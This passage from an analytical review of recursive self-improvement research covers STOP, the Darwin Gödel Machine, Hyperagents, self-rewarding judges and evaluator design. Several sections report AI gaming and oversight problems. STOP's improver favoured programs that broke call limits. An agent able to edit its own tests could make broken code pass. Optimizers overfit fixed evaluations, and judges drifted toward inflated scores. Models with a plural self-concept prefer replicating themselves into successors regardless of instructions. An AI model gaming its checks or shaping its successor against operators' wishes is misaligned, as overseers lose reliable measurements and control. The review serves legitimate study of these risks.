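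The objection applies less to R1 and R2, because both sides of each comparison face the same new failures. Suppose an updated improver takes 100 trials to make its second improvement, the same number the old improver took to make the first. If the old improver would have needed 130 trials for the second, the update saved 30 trials, but the record of past rounds doesn't show this. Chen and colleagues note that a later improver can outperform an earlier one from the same starting point even when the system's scores have not risen from round to round. A flat record is therefore not evidence that the improver hasn't gotten better, unless someone has also run the old improver on the new problem.

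The apparent size of the later gain also depends on the unit. If a coding agent's repair rate rises from 80% to 90% and then to 95%, the second gain is half the first in percentage points. The two gains are equal when measured by the share of remaining failures removed, since each halves the number of bugs the agent can't repair. If both steps took the same work, the agent has become worse at improving by the first measure and stayed the same by the second. Sunehag leaves it to the evaluator to define which gains are comparable, so experimenters have to choose the unit before the first round and keep it.

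## Self-modifying agents put to the tests

Researchers discussing recursive self-improvement in practice keep returning to the same few systems, most of which became known for a rising benchmark score. Whether a system passes the tests depends less on that score than on what it could edit, what its designers kept fixed, and whether they also ran it with an earlier version making the changes. The most informative runs with an earlier version come from the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents.

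### A program that rewrites itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program that they call the seed improver. It receives some code and a way of scoring that code, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns whichever scores highest. If I is the improver, u the score, s the code and L the language model, the new code is

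s′ = I(u, s, L)

Here s can also be the improver's own source. To score an improver, the researchers let it work on a set of ordinary tasks, D, and average the results:

û(I) = the average of u(I(u, s, L)) over the tasks in D

Each round then applies the current improver to itself:

I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L)

I(t−1) appears twice on the right-hand side, first as the program that makes the improvements and then as the program being improved. The language model, the scoring and the outer loop never change.

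The main task was a noisy version of the parity problem. Each string of ten bits has a label giving the parity of a hidden subset of its bits, but a few labels are wrong, and a program has to predict the correct labels for new strings. With GPT-4, the average score on unseen instances started at about 61% and rose over one to three rounds of rewriting. GPT-4 wrote several well-known search methods into the improver, such as keeping the best few attempts and extending each of them. With GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average performance fell. GPT-3.5 started slightly higher than GPT-4, at 65%, but only three of its 25 runs gained 3% or more. One change GPT-3.5 tried, replacing random strings in the code, did little damage to a short solution for the parity task but damaged the improver, which is longer.

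The best evidence in the paper is a transfer test. Zelikman and colleagues took an improver that GPT-4 had rewritten over four rounds on noisy parity and compared it with the seed improver on five tasks it had never worked on. Both started from the same initial solutions, and the rewritten improver scored higher on all five tasks. On 3-SAT, which asks for values that make a logical formula true, it reached 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the seed improver. On a variant of the quadratic assignment problem, the scores were much closer, at 22.1% and 20.6%.

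So the improver had become better at improving programs, but Zelikman and colleagues warn that such an improver isn't necessarily better at rewriting improvers. One could test this directly by giving the seed improver and a later one the same improver to rewrite, then comparing the results.

STOP also shows how a loop can get around an equal-budget comparison on its own. The researchers did not strictly enforce the limits on calls to the language model. Most of the generated programs kept to the limits at first, but programs that exceeded the limits scored higher, so the improver favored them.

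Zelikman and colleagues say that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement because the language model does not change. Their definition is stricter than the stronger reading of participation, which requires that later rounds use a revised update procedure. STOP meets that requirement, since each round generates and chooses changes with a program that the previous round revised. Their caution is still reasonable, because the same seed improver got better with one model and worse with two others, so much of the ability to improve came from the unchanged language model.

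### Agents that edit their own code

Gödel Agent is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it has no proof searcher to approve its rewrites. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* notes that it works by monkey patching, which means replacing parts of a program while the program runs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) counts it among the few systems whose procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. Gödel Agent therefore meets the stronger reading whenever it rewrites that procedure and then uses the new version. Whether its changes last is less certain, because a patch to a running program disappears when the program stops unless something writes the new code to disk. That depends on how the operator ends and restarts a run.

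SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, edits its whole Python codebase. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how the system tests its agents on benchmarks and puts the best one so far in charge of the next change. One part of that agent studies the archive of earlier versions and proposes an improvement, another part writes the code, and an independent check follows.

In one run of fifteen iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SICA's accuracy rose from 17% to a peak of 53% on 50 questions from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out that the reported figure came from the same benchmarks used to select the agents, which tends to overstate the best agent's performance. There was also no control run in which the original agent made every edit. Without one, the results don't rule out that SICA acquired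 better tools for fixing bugs but got no better at editing agents.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its fixed editor

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, did run that control. Their system starts from one simple coding agent that has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. It keeps an archive of agents and draws a parent from it at each of 80 iterations. It is more likely to draw agents with high scores and less likely to draw those that already have many working children, but every agent has some chance. The parent looks at the logs of its own failures, proposes a feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

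The agents can change their tools, prompts and workflow, but not the language model, the benchmark, the archive or the rule for selecting parents.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. These numbers made the system famous, but they belong to the models of the time. The comparison with restricted versions of the system has lasted better. (The Polyglot scores here come from a subset of 50 tasks.)

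| Run | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent edits itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the third row, the starting agent edits every member of the archive and never benefits from the changes it makes. It still produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so more than half of the improvement needed no recursion. The remaining 11 and 10 points appeared only when the improved agents did the editing. Gains in the fixed-editor run also came early and then tapered off, while the full system kept improving.

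Some of the difference arises because the full run produced fewer broken agents. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of its agents could still edit code (about 41 of 80 attempts), compared with 32.5% (26 of 80) in the run with the fixed editor. This is also fairly direct evidence of participation, because it describes the changes themselves rather than the scores that followed.

In the last row, the agents edited themselves but had no archive. After 80 iterations they had gained three points on one benchmark and nothing on the other, a much worse result than the run with no self-editing achieved. An agent that damages its ability to edit must use that damaged ability to make the next change, so agents that take part in the next round pass on mistakes as readily as improvements. The archive lets the system return to an undamaged ancestor.

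The 11-point difference is limited evidence of recursive self-improvement. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the ten-point gap there is unlikely to be luck unless runs with the fixed editor vary much more. But the comparison is between whole runs, not a swap test in which both editors start from the same agent. The runs also selected agents using the same benchmark on which the result was reported.

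Some of the agents learned to attempt a task several times and have a language model pick the best solution. This is best-of-N sampling, built into the agent as a lasting change, and it raises a benchmark score partly by using more computation on each bug.

Results with other language models are uneven. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent that the system had developed on SWE-bench scored 59.5%, against 19.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, where the search had used o3-mini for testing, a similar change of model gave the developed agent 36.8%, against 35.6% for the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues take both results as signs that the improvements generalize, but the second gain is only 1.2 percentage points.

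All of this depends on what they call a key assumption, that a higher score on coding tasks means a better ability to modify oneself. This is plausible for an agent that modifies itself by writing code, but they did not measure the two abilities separately.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, tested this assumption by comparing each agent's benchmark score with the later performance of its descendants. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, according to Luo and colleagues. Results from the Darwin Gödel Machine had already hinted that an agent's score is an imperfect guide to how well its descendants will perform, since the line leading to the best SWE-bench agent twice passed through an agent that scored below its parent.

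The best current agent could be a poor starting point for later versions. One version of the coding agent might gain five points by scattering special cases for common bugs through its code, which the next editor then has to work around. A lower-scoring version that keeps a clean log of its failures gives the next editor more useful information.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore scores an agent by the pooled test results of its clade, which is the agent together with its descendants. This measure is called *clade metaproductivity*. Pooled scores of this kind predicted the performance of descendants much better, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.78.

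The system uses these scores to decide which agent to edit next, by a method called Thompson sampling. In its standard form, a clade with s successes and f failures receives a random draw from the distribution Beta(s + 1, f + 1), and the clade with the highest draw wins. Take some invented numbers:

- Agent A repairs 50% of bugs, but its clade has only 30 successes in 100 tests. The draw has a mean of about 0.30.
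- Agent B repairs 40%, and its clade has 45 successes in 100. The draw has a mean of about 0.45.
- Agent C is new, with 2 successes in 4. The mean is 0.50, but the draw could fall almost anywhere.

Selection by benchmark score would pick A over B. Thompson sampling nearly always ranks B above A, and it often picks C because C has had so few tests. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* mentions a theorem that links this to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Under certain assumptions, knowing the true metaproductivity of every agent would be enough to simulate one. A real system has only estimates from a limited number of tests.

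The practical gain so far is modest. In one run each, with the same starting agent and a budget of 800 evaluations, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (56.7%), the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32 (53.3%) and SICA's solved 30 (50.0%). More encouragingly, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent also solved 83 of 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that had played no part in the search, while the starting agent solved 72.

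Metaproductivity is a good guide to where to search, but it does not measure recursive gain. Descendants inherit their ancestor's tools, so a clade can score well because its ancestor was already strong, even if the descendants added little. The score also doesn't account for how much work each improvement took. Nobody has yet reported a Huxley-Gödel run in which the starting agent made every edit, so Luo and colleagues do not count the Huxley-Gödel results as evidence that the agent became better at making improvements.

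### Editing the editor

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a hand-written step turned logs of failed tasks into an instruction about what to change next, and no agent could alter that step. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. They also wanted a system that did not depend on the task being coding. In their example, getting better at writing poems does not make an agent better at modifying its own code.

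A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, such as predicting whether a conference will accept a paper. The meta agent changes the program, including its own code. Both start out simple. The task agent makes one call to a language model, and the meta agent is told where to find the code and earlier results, how many iterations remain, and that it may modify anything in the codebase. The language model and the tests stay fixed. In the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents does too.

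In the fixed-improver control, the system had to write reward code for a simulated four-legged robot. The median test score was 0.372 when the meta agent could revise itself and 0.213 when the initial meta agent was kept for the same number of iterations. Luo and colleagues, who cite these figures, note that each condition had five runs, more than most such comparisons have.

The transfer test goes further by trying the improver on a task outside those it was developed on. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents developed on paper review and robot rewards and applied them to grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The meta agents could not change during this test. Those from the earlier runs raised the grading score by 0.630, while the initial one did not raise it.

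When the researchers separated a transferred hyperagent's meta agent from the task agent transferred with it, they found that nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. The meta agent had learned fairly general methods, such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts and tracking how each version performed. These methods are useful for many kinds of task, which may be why they still helped after the move from robots to mathematics.

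This is close to R1, the first link of recursion. It is also closer to a swap test than anything in the Darwin Gödel Machine, since both meta agents faced the same new domain. It does not reach R2, because the test measured how well a meta agent produces task agents, not how well it produces the next meta agent. The robot experiment comes closer to measuring the latter and shows that letting the meta agent revise itself helped. But no run had the meta agent revise itself without access to what it had learned, so part of the gain could have come from the opportunity to revise rather than from any lessons.

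Zhang and colleagues say that their results, which come from finite benchmarks with a frozen language model, do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

### Fast and slow changes

An agent could also update different kinds of skill at different speeds. The coding agent might quickly change task skills, such as the time-zone note, and more slowly change meta-skills, such as the advice to find two other bugs with the same cause before saving a note.

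It makes sense for the agent to change its notes more often than its rule for writing them. It can try a new note on the next suitable bug, but it has to write and use several notes before it can tell whether the rule was any good. If it changed the rule after every bug, it could not link the quality of its notes to any one version of the rule.

A slower layer of meta-skills still doesn't prove that the system has become better at improving itself, because changes to the task skills could account for the whole rise in score. The natural control would be to freeze the meta-skills, let the task skills keep changing, and compare the result with the full system. A second test could freeze the task skills and apply the old and new meta-skills to the same failures.

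### Newer controls

Several systems from 2026 include such controls, and their effects are smaller than the headline gains of the earlier systems. Luo and colleagues give the figures below.

SpecRSI trains its improver on completed searches, then compares the original and updated improvers on the same artifact, which is nearly a swap test. The updated improver gained 6.9 percentage points, and the original gained 5.7. The rule that trains the improver never changes, and some conditions used more training resources than others.

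VERSE has an optimizer that can revise its own prompts, skills, tools and notes, as well as the harness of the agent it works on. On software tasks not used in the search, the self-revising optimizer reached 41.05% when it could check its edits by running them. A fixed optimizer reached 39.20%, and the checks alone gave 39.81%. Without such checks, self-revision never produced a harness that beat the initial one in validation. Each condition was run only once, so a difference of one or two points could easily disappear if the experiment were repeated. The failure without checks is more informative because it agrees with the Darwin Gödel Machine run that had no archive. Both results indicate that self-editing needs some way to reject bad edits.

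In *Predict Before You Modify*, an agent uses a model to forecast the effect of each proposed change to itself, then revises the model after seeing the real effect. This is a sensible form of repair knowledge, but when the researchers froze the forecasting model as a control, the confidence intervals for its contribution included zero.

### How the reviews read the evidence

Nearly all of these systems, including STOP in 2023, count as recursive self-improvement under a broad definition. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised version for later work and further improvement.

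Reviews that require the improver itself to get better are more reserved. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* concludes that existing systems can keep useful changes and that, in limited settings, they improve how they produce later updates, but it finds no evidence of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues are stricter in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, placing virtually all current agents at the weak level of Yampolskiy's classification and saying that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level.

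The stricter verdict seems right about deployed systems but a little too sweeping for research prototypes. Yampolskiy's strong level requires a system to have become better at improving. A meta agent that works when transferred to mathematics grading, where its earlier version achieves nothing, is evidence of this within one benchmark. The phrase "in limited settings" describes this evidence well, because the tests are automatic and easy to run, the language model stays fixed, and the experiments cover few rounds.

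There is less evidence for robots. Luo and colleagues list fifteen robot systems whose papers or project materials use the language of recursive self-improvement, and none establishes R1 or R2. PhysEvo has the most suitable design. Its meta-agent revises a robot agent's tools and skills, as well as its own diagnostic tools. In simulation, PhysEvo scored 62.0% on unfamiliar layouts, against 47.2% for the strongest published comparison, but there was no run with the diagnostic tools frozen.

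HARBOR, which designs reward code, has a similar gap. Drawing on its earlier experience, it redesigned the code for a block-stacking task in 30 minutes instead of four hours. But the task was the same, and there was no control with the memory frozen, so the saving may come only from reuse.

The two reviews do not conflict. A coding agent can try 80 versions of itself in two weeks and discard the broken ones, whereas a robot needs slow physical trials to judge each revision. The lack of a controlled result in robotics is due more to the difficulty of running the experiment than to any inability of robots to improve in this way.

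The table below sets each system against the tests. Its last column refers to the ability to improve, not to benchmark scores.

| System | Persistence | Reuse | Participation | Revised procedure | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | Yes, in the improver's code | Yes, on five new tasks | Yes, each improver rewrites itself | Yes, inside a fixed outer loop | Yes for improving other programs, with GPT-4; not shown for rewriting improvers |
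| Gödel Agent | Only if the patched code outlasts the run | Yes, within a run | Yes, by design | Yes, when it rewrites its own modification code | Not isolated |
| SICA | Yes | Yes | Yes, the best agent makes the next edit | Partly, through edits to its own code | Not isolated, for lack of a fixed editor |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes, improved agents make more usable successors | Partly; the archive, parent rule and instruction step stay fixed | 11 and 10 points over a fixed editor, comparing whole runs |
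| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly; the selection method stays fixed | Not isolated |
| Hyperagents | Yes | Yes, across domains | Yes | Yes, the meta agent edits itself | 0.372 against 0.213 with a fixed meta agent, plus transfer to mathematics grading |

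## Whether the evaluator must improve too

The meta agents in the Hyperagents experiments could rewrite themselves, but not the code that scored the results. According to the AI engineer Philipp Schmid, that is enough to disqualify them. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, his essay of August 2026, he argues that a loop with a fixed external evaluator is self-improvement but not recursion. The argument has five steps:

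1. A system can search for improvements only if something distinguishes better from worse, and the system must not control it. An agent that can edit its own tests can change one so that broken code passes.
2. In current systems, this standard stays fixed and outside the agent. The agent may edit its prompts, tools, memory and harness code, while people set the objective and hide the real score.
3. Under a fixed standard, further rounds can only raise the score on the same measure.
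4. A recursive system would also get better at judging, so that later rounds face a harder test that it still can't cheat.
5. No public system does this, so recursive self-improvement has not yet arrived.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which doesn't follow from Schmid's definition. He defines recursive self-improvement as a loop in which a system makes a lasting change that improves both its future performance and its ability to produce further improvements. He adds the condition about the evaluator afterwards, but an agent could meet the definition by getting better at finding changes, without anyone changing the tests.

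A good reason to add this requirement is that a system can improve beyond what a fixed test can measure. If the evaluator is a set of 100 old bugs and the coding agent already repairs 97, the test can register at most three more repairs, however much better the agent becomes. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) partly supports Schmid. It includes in recursive self-improvement improving how a system evaluates its own progress, identifies its limitations and develops new capabilities, but it doesn't require each round to use a harder test.

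### Getting better under the same standard

The third step leaves out the difference between a score and the work needed to raise it. If the coding agent needs 100 trial edits for one gain and 60 for the next comparable gain on the same bugs, it has become better at improving even though the test has not changed. This is the recursive gain that Sunehag looks for.

He needs the evaluator to stay fixed so that gains can be compared. If someone replaces the test after the first gain, the drop from 100 edits to 60 could mean that the agent has improved, or that points are easier to earn on the new test. On a harder test, the agent might need 120 edits and appear to have got worse, even though its predecessor would have needed 200.

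A fixed evaluator can still set a rising target, as Sunehag's does, because each generation has to beat the one that produced it. Schmid writes of raising both the bar and the ruler, but the bar can rise without any change to the ruler, just as high-jump officials raise the bar and measure every height with the same tape.

Other accounts of recursion also don't require the evaluator to improve. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, both links of recursion concern the improver, and the system can't alter the test that decides whether they hold. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* gives every agent in a run the same evaluation budget, checks gains on tasks not used for selection, and compares the discovered agents with a strong human-developed research agent.

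### Two evaluators

Schmid and Sunehag mostly discuss different kinds of evaluator. An *inner evaluator* works inside the loop and decides which changes to keep. An *outer evaluator* measures whether the loop is working, but its results aren't used to choose changes. When the coding agent tries each new note on two old bugs, that trial is its inner evaluator. If its developers also keep 200 bugs out of the loop and test every version of the agent on them, that test is the outer evaluator.

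Luo and colleagues' notation covers both the inner evaluator, e, which is one of the four parts of a learning procedure, and the outer evaluator, which supplies the result J.

Suppose the coding agent finds that testing a note on two old bugs is too weak a check, because some notes pass and later cause trouble. It starts testing each note on five bugs, including one to which the note should not apply. The agent has made its own standard stricter, as Schmid asks, while the 200 hidden bugs stay the same, as Sunehag asks. Developers can then use the hidden bugs to compare the agents that each version of the check produces and see whether the stricter check helped. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* requires this separation because standards of behaviour must be testable independently of the rule being revised. It describes VeriFine, a system that revises its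 judges, calibrates them against people, and then uses them to choose later training material for driving and robot navigation. VeriFine restarts each policy from a common base, so differences between policies are easier to attribute to the new judge.

*RSI-Env* shows why the outer measurement has to be broad. In one run, an agent with an open-ended goal received no benchmark scores and relied on its own local evaluations. Its accuracy rose from 65.2% to 73.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but fell from 82.0% to 77.2% on SimpleQA. In another run, which aimed to improve knowledge, accuracy rose on SimpleQA but fell to 53.0% on GPQA Diamond. Someone who measured only the intended ability would have missed the loss.

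Two disagreements remain after this distinction. One is whether the inner evaluator has to improve. I don't think it does. A procedure can improve by collecting more informative experience or by using its experience better, and I see no clear reason to require progress in e but not in the other three parts. A poor inner evaluator may well limit a particular system, but we would need experiments to find out.

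The other concerns the outer evaluator, which can also become too easy to measure further improvement. Once the agent repairs all 200 hidden bugs, somebody has to write harder ones. The developers can preserve the comparison by running the old and new agents on both sets before they retire the first. Schmid would then object that people are still deciding what counts as a win. He doubts that current systems could take this over, and cites a Princeton-led study in which agents could do much of the engineering in AI research but struggled to choose original and useful directions. That is a fair point about how much depends on people, but a system can still become better at making improvements while people write the tests used to judge it.

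### When a model judges its own training data

An inner evaluator that changes creates its own risk, most clearly when the model being trained is also the judge. Gong and colleagues give Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding language models, both from 2024, as examples of systems that use generated judgments in the improvement loop.

In the self-rewarding method, model M(t) writes several answers to each prompt x and then, following a written scoring guide, rates each answer out of five. Call the rating r(t). The best and worst answers form a pair:

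y⁺ = the answer with the highest r(t)(x, y)

y⁻ = the answer with the lowest r(t)(x, y)

Training on many such pairs makes answers like y⁺ more likely and answers like y⁻ less likely. The resulting model, M(t+1), writes the next answers and supplies the next ratings, r(t+1). The judge therefore changes every round, although the later rounds don't train it specifically to judge.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* reports results for three successive versions of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters. Their win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by another model, rose from about 10% to 15% and then 20%. These win rates are harder to interpret because the average answer also more than doubled in length, and models tend to favour long answers when judging. Agreement between the model's own judgments and human rankings of answers, which tests the inner evaluator more directly, rose from about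 79% to 82%, so the evaluator improved a little by a human standard.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* trains the judge as well. The model writes two judgments of the same answer, then acts as a "meta-judge" to pick the better one, and training uses those choices too. With Llama 3 8B and a correction for length, the win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. But the meta-judge came to prefer judgments that awarded higher scores, and the judge's ratings moved towards the maximum of five, where they would provide little information about what to keep.

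A judge's blind spot could grow from one round to the next. Suppose a short, correct answer deserves 4 and a padded one deserves 3, but the judge adds half a point to the padded one for its length. The short answer still wins, 4 to 3.5. When two answers are nearly equal in quality, though, the longer one wins, and the model trains on those choices. If that training also raises the judge's bonus for length to 1.5, the padded answer beats the short one, 4.5 to 4, and the next round trains the model on a choice of the clearly worse answer.

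Gong and colleagues call changes in the criteria for judging updates *evaluator drift*. They distinguish it from *selection distortion*, which even a fixed judge can cause. In the example, a judge whose bonus for padding stayed at half a point would keep favouring padded answers in close cases, but would never prefer one to an answer that was a full point better. They say only that blind spots "may be reinforced" when a system revises its evaluator using outputs that the evaluator selected. That depends on what else is used in the training, and fresh human rankings could correct the judge.

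Newer work uses the same arrangement for tasks that are hard for people to judge. Tang (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, had one model propose, run and evaluate its own multi-agent workflows, and then trained it on the records. After two cycles, performance per output token on four open-ended benchmarks was 1.2 to 1.6 times higher. Tang argues that the improved model is also a better evaluator. The benchmark gains are compatible with this, but the model could also have learned to produce better workflows without becoming a better judge. Having the old and new models rank the same workflows would test whether the judging improved.

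### What an outside standard can and cannot prevent

*Generalized Agent Iteration* (Yuan, 2026) extends generalized policy iteration, the classical reinforcement learning pattern of alternately evaluating and improving a policy. It treats recursion and the source of the evaluation standard as separate questions. The first question is whether the improving mechanism is part of the agent, and this alone separates recursive self-improvement from classical policy improvement. The second is whether the standard has its grounds outside the agent. Depending on the answer to the second question, a system is anchored, subject to goal drift, or fully self-referential.

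On Yuan's account, an agent that rewrites its own improver under a fixed external test is both recursive and anchored, whereas Schmid would say it is not recursive. Yuan's account seems better to me because a system can have a safeguard and still count as recursive.

However, an outside standard constrains only what it measures. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a loop can accept a series of updates that each raise a fixed, time-limited score while the true score falls. For example, suppose an agent solves all ten tasks in a test, but always just after the time limit, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. If each update makes one solution fast enough to count and breaks another slow one, both scores are 5 after five updates. This can happen without anyone tampering with the test or the agent trying to deceive anyone. The paper proposes keeping the short limit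 for everyday selection and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one, which would reveal the lost solutions. This amounts to a fast inner evaluator and a slower outer one.

The choice of baseline also matters, because small changes can add up. *SAHOO* (2026), a set of safeguards for self-improving models, measures drift from the initial model rather than the previous version. If each round is allowed to shift a model's behaviour by up to 1%, twenty rounds could each pass a comparison with the previous version while the total shift approached 20%.

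### Hidden tasks

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) provides an outer evaluator for agents that improve other agents. A language model, called the optimizer, tries to improve a simple harness for a target agent. It sees detailed results on one set of cases and only an overall score on a second. A third set is hidden. The optimizer can run the equivalent of four full passes through each visible set. It must then nominate one harness, and a separate server scores that harness on the hidden cases. These cases aren't in the optimizer's computing environment, so keeping them hidden doesn't depend on the optimizer following instructions.

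The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the optimizer achieved:

g = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

On OfficeQA, which asks questions about documents, the starting harness scored 0.341. The best average gain, 0.63 with Claude Opus 5, therefore corresponds to a score of about 0.76. Results varied widely across the experiment's 111 runs, which used five optimizer models on four tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra made no clear difference on two tasks.

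In most runs, the best score visible to the optimizer during its search overstated how well the nominated harness did on the hidden cases. Ursekar and colleagues don't attribute this entirely to overfitting, since the hidden cases may have been harder. They call the benchmark "hack-resistant, not hackproof" because an optimizer can still learn tricks that suit a fixed evaluation.

Schmid objects that the benchmark measures whether an edit raises scores, but not whether later rounds face a harder test. The benchmark also doesn't test recursion in Sunehag's sense, since the optimizer edits another agent and stays the same itself. But Ursekar and colleagues also ran five successive GPT releases as optimizers on OfficeQA, with the same starting harness, target model, budget and hidden cases. The gain rose with every release, from 0.03 to 0.49. OpenAI produced those releases, so no system improved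 itself, but the result does show that a fixed test can detect growth in an optimizer's ability to improve another agent.

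## What counts as the self, and how much people may do

Five successive GPT releases got better at improving another agent's harness, but none of them improved itself, because OpenAI produced each release. That conclusion treats each GPT model as the system. If the system is OpenAI, including its staff, computers and models, then the system got better at this task, and its earlier models may have helped it do so.

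A *system boundary*, in Sunehag's terms, specifies which parts belong to the system for a comparison. In his example, a harness builds a prompt and passes it to a language model. The prompt is a product of the system's own computation if the boundary encloses the whole workflow, but it is input from outside if the boundary encloses only the model.

All the earlier tests need a boundary between the system and its surroundings. If the coding agent's memory file belongs to its surroundings, saving a note doesn't change the agent, so the reset test shows no change. The replacement test requires specifying which worker to swap. When an engineer spends an hour advising a model, that hour counts as the system's work if the system is the company, but the advice counts as task input if the system is the model. An evaluator can also be outside the agent but inside the company that built it.

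### One program, three boundaries

Suppose a company runs its newest language model, M1, as a coding agent. An engineer asks for a program that removes faulty examples from the company's training data. M1 writes it, the engineer approves it, and the company trains a successor, M2, on the cleaned data. M2 then replaces M1 in the harness and writes the next version of the program.

If the self is **the weights alone**, nothing has improved itself, because M1's weights haven't changed and M2 has a separate set. The loop can be recursive only if "self" means a line of successive models. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" this way, for an AI system that designs and creates a better one, which then does the same. But M1 only wrote one program and did not design or create M2.

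If the self is **the model plus its harness**, it is an agent with replaceable parts. The company replaces the weights but keeps the prompts, tools and memory files, so we can speak of one agent that has changed. The loop is recursive on the weaker reading of participation, because the agent helped bring about the change and the changed agent writes the next program. But much of the loop lies outside the agent, including the engineer's review, the training code and the computers.

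If the self is **the company**, an organization whose parts include people, the whole loop happens inside it. The cleaning program stays in the company's code, the next training run uses it, and the resulting model revises it. This also meets the stronger reading, because the program is part of the procedure that updates the weights.

| Boundary | What changes | Is the loop recursive? | What "self" means |
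|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | Nothing in M1 | Only as a lineage, and only if M1 does enough to count as M2's maker | A line of models |
| Model plus harness | The weights inside a continuing agent | On the weaker reading, with part of the loop outside | An agent with replaceable parts |
| Company | The training code and the models | Yes, on both readings | An organization that includes people |

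The loop is most clearly recursive when the whole company counts as the self, but this is also where recursion is least surprising, because companies used their tools to make better ones long before they had language models. A claim about a company therefore needs to include what the AI contributed. A frozen control could measure this by running the next round with the same staff, computers and budget, but with M1 instead of M2.

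*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adopts a boundary like this one, which may include researchers, laboratories and evaluation procedures. It also considers a wider boundary that contains several labs. For a single lab, its model takes the ratio of how much an improvement in AI helps later research to how quickly that research gets harder. Small improvements compound if the ratio is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. With several labs, the ratios form a matrix K, where K(i, j) is the effect on lab i of an improvement at lab j, and the largest eigenvalue of K replaces the single ratio. If two labs each have a ratio of 0.8 for their own improvements and 0.3 for the other's, the largest eigenvalue is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so improvements compound across the pair even though they would fade in either lab alone.

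*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) argues that the unit of progress is the loop rather than the model. Across 22 domains, it found that having a self-improvement loop depended on whether a machine could check the results, not on how well models did the work.

Some accounts also require the system to understand or refer to itself, which none of these boundaries guarantees. Steve Omohundro's 2007 definition, quoted in Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), requires a system that understands its own behaviour and can change itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that recursive self-improvement depends on self-reference. Yet M1 could write the cleaning program without any information about itself or the successor that will train on the data.

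A model's conception of itself may still affect what it does for a successor. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that models with a plural self-conception acknowledge other selves, accept substitution by them and prefer to replicate themselves. Such a model might treat its successor as another self and have a reason to reproduce itself in that successor, regardless of its instructions. The paper tests this by letting models configure a successor, which they can train as their own continuation, as an individual subordinate to them, or as one that follows the operator. A company that lets M1 choose M2's training data has reason to care which option M1 would pick, even if the company regards itself as the self-improving system.

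### Recursion and autonomy

An engineer chose M1's task and approved its code, but the loop could still be recursive. Loop closure is a separate measure of how much of the round people carry out.

Either property can occur without the other. If the coding agent uses its current learning rules to draft the next ones but an engineer has to approve each draft, the loop is recursive but far from closed. Self-Refine's loop runs without people but isn't recursive, because it doesn't change the model.

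The July 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* separates the two questions in a grid of 1,250 papers. One axis is what the system improves:

| What the system improves | Papers |
|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use, including outputs, memory and harness | 393 |
| Its weights, through a training phase | 340 |
| Its evaluator | 318 |
| The research process itself | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. The other axis is who validates an improvement. With a *human in the loop*, a person reviews each change. With a *human on the loop*, an automatic signal evaluates the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to release. In a *closed loop*, the system generates, validates and applies its changes without human review.

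Our example has a human in the loop. If the company accepted or rejected the cleaning program automatically, based on a benchmark score, and people only audited each new model, the example would have a human on the loop. M1, M2 and the program could be the same in both arrangements.

Most of the surveyed work has a human on the loop, and few systems are fully closed. The survey considers a closed loop that rewrites its own evaluator to be the most consequential combination. It also describes how systems became more reliable by becoming less autonomous. Early systems often had a model criticize its own reasoning, but without outside feedback this mostly failed and sometimes made answers worse. Newer systems usually rely on an external signal, such as the result of running code.

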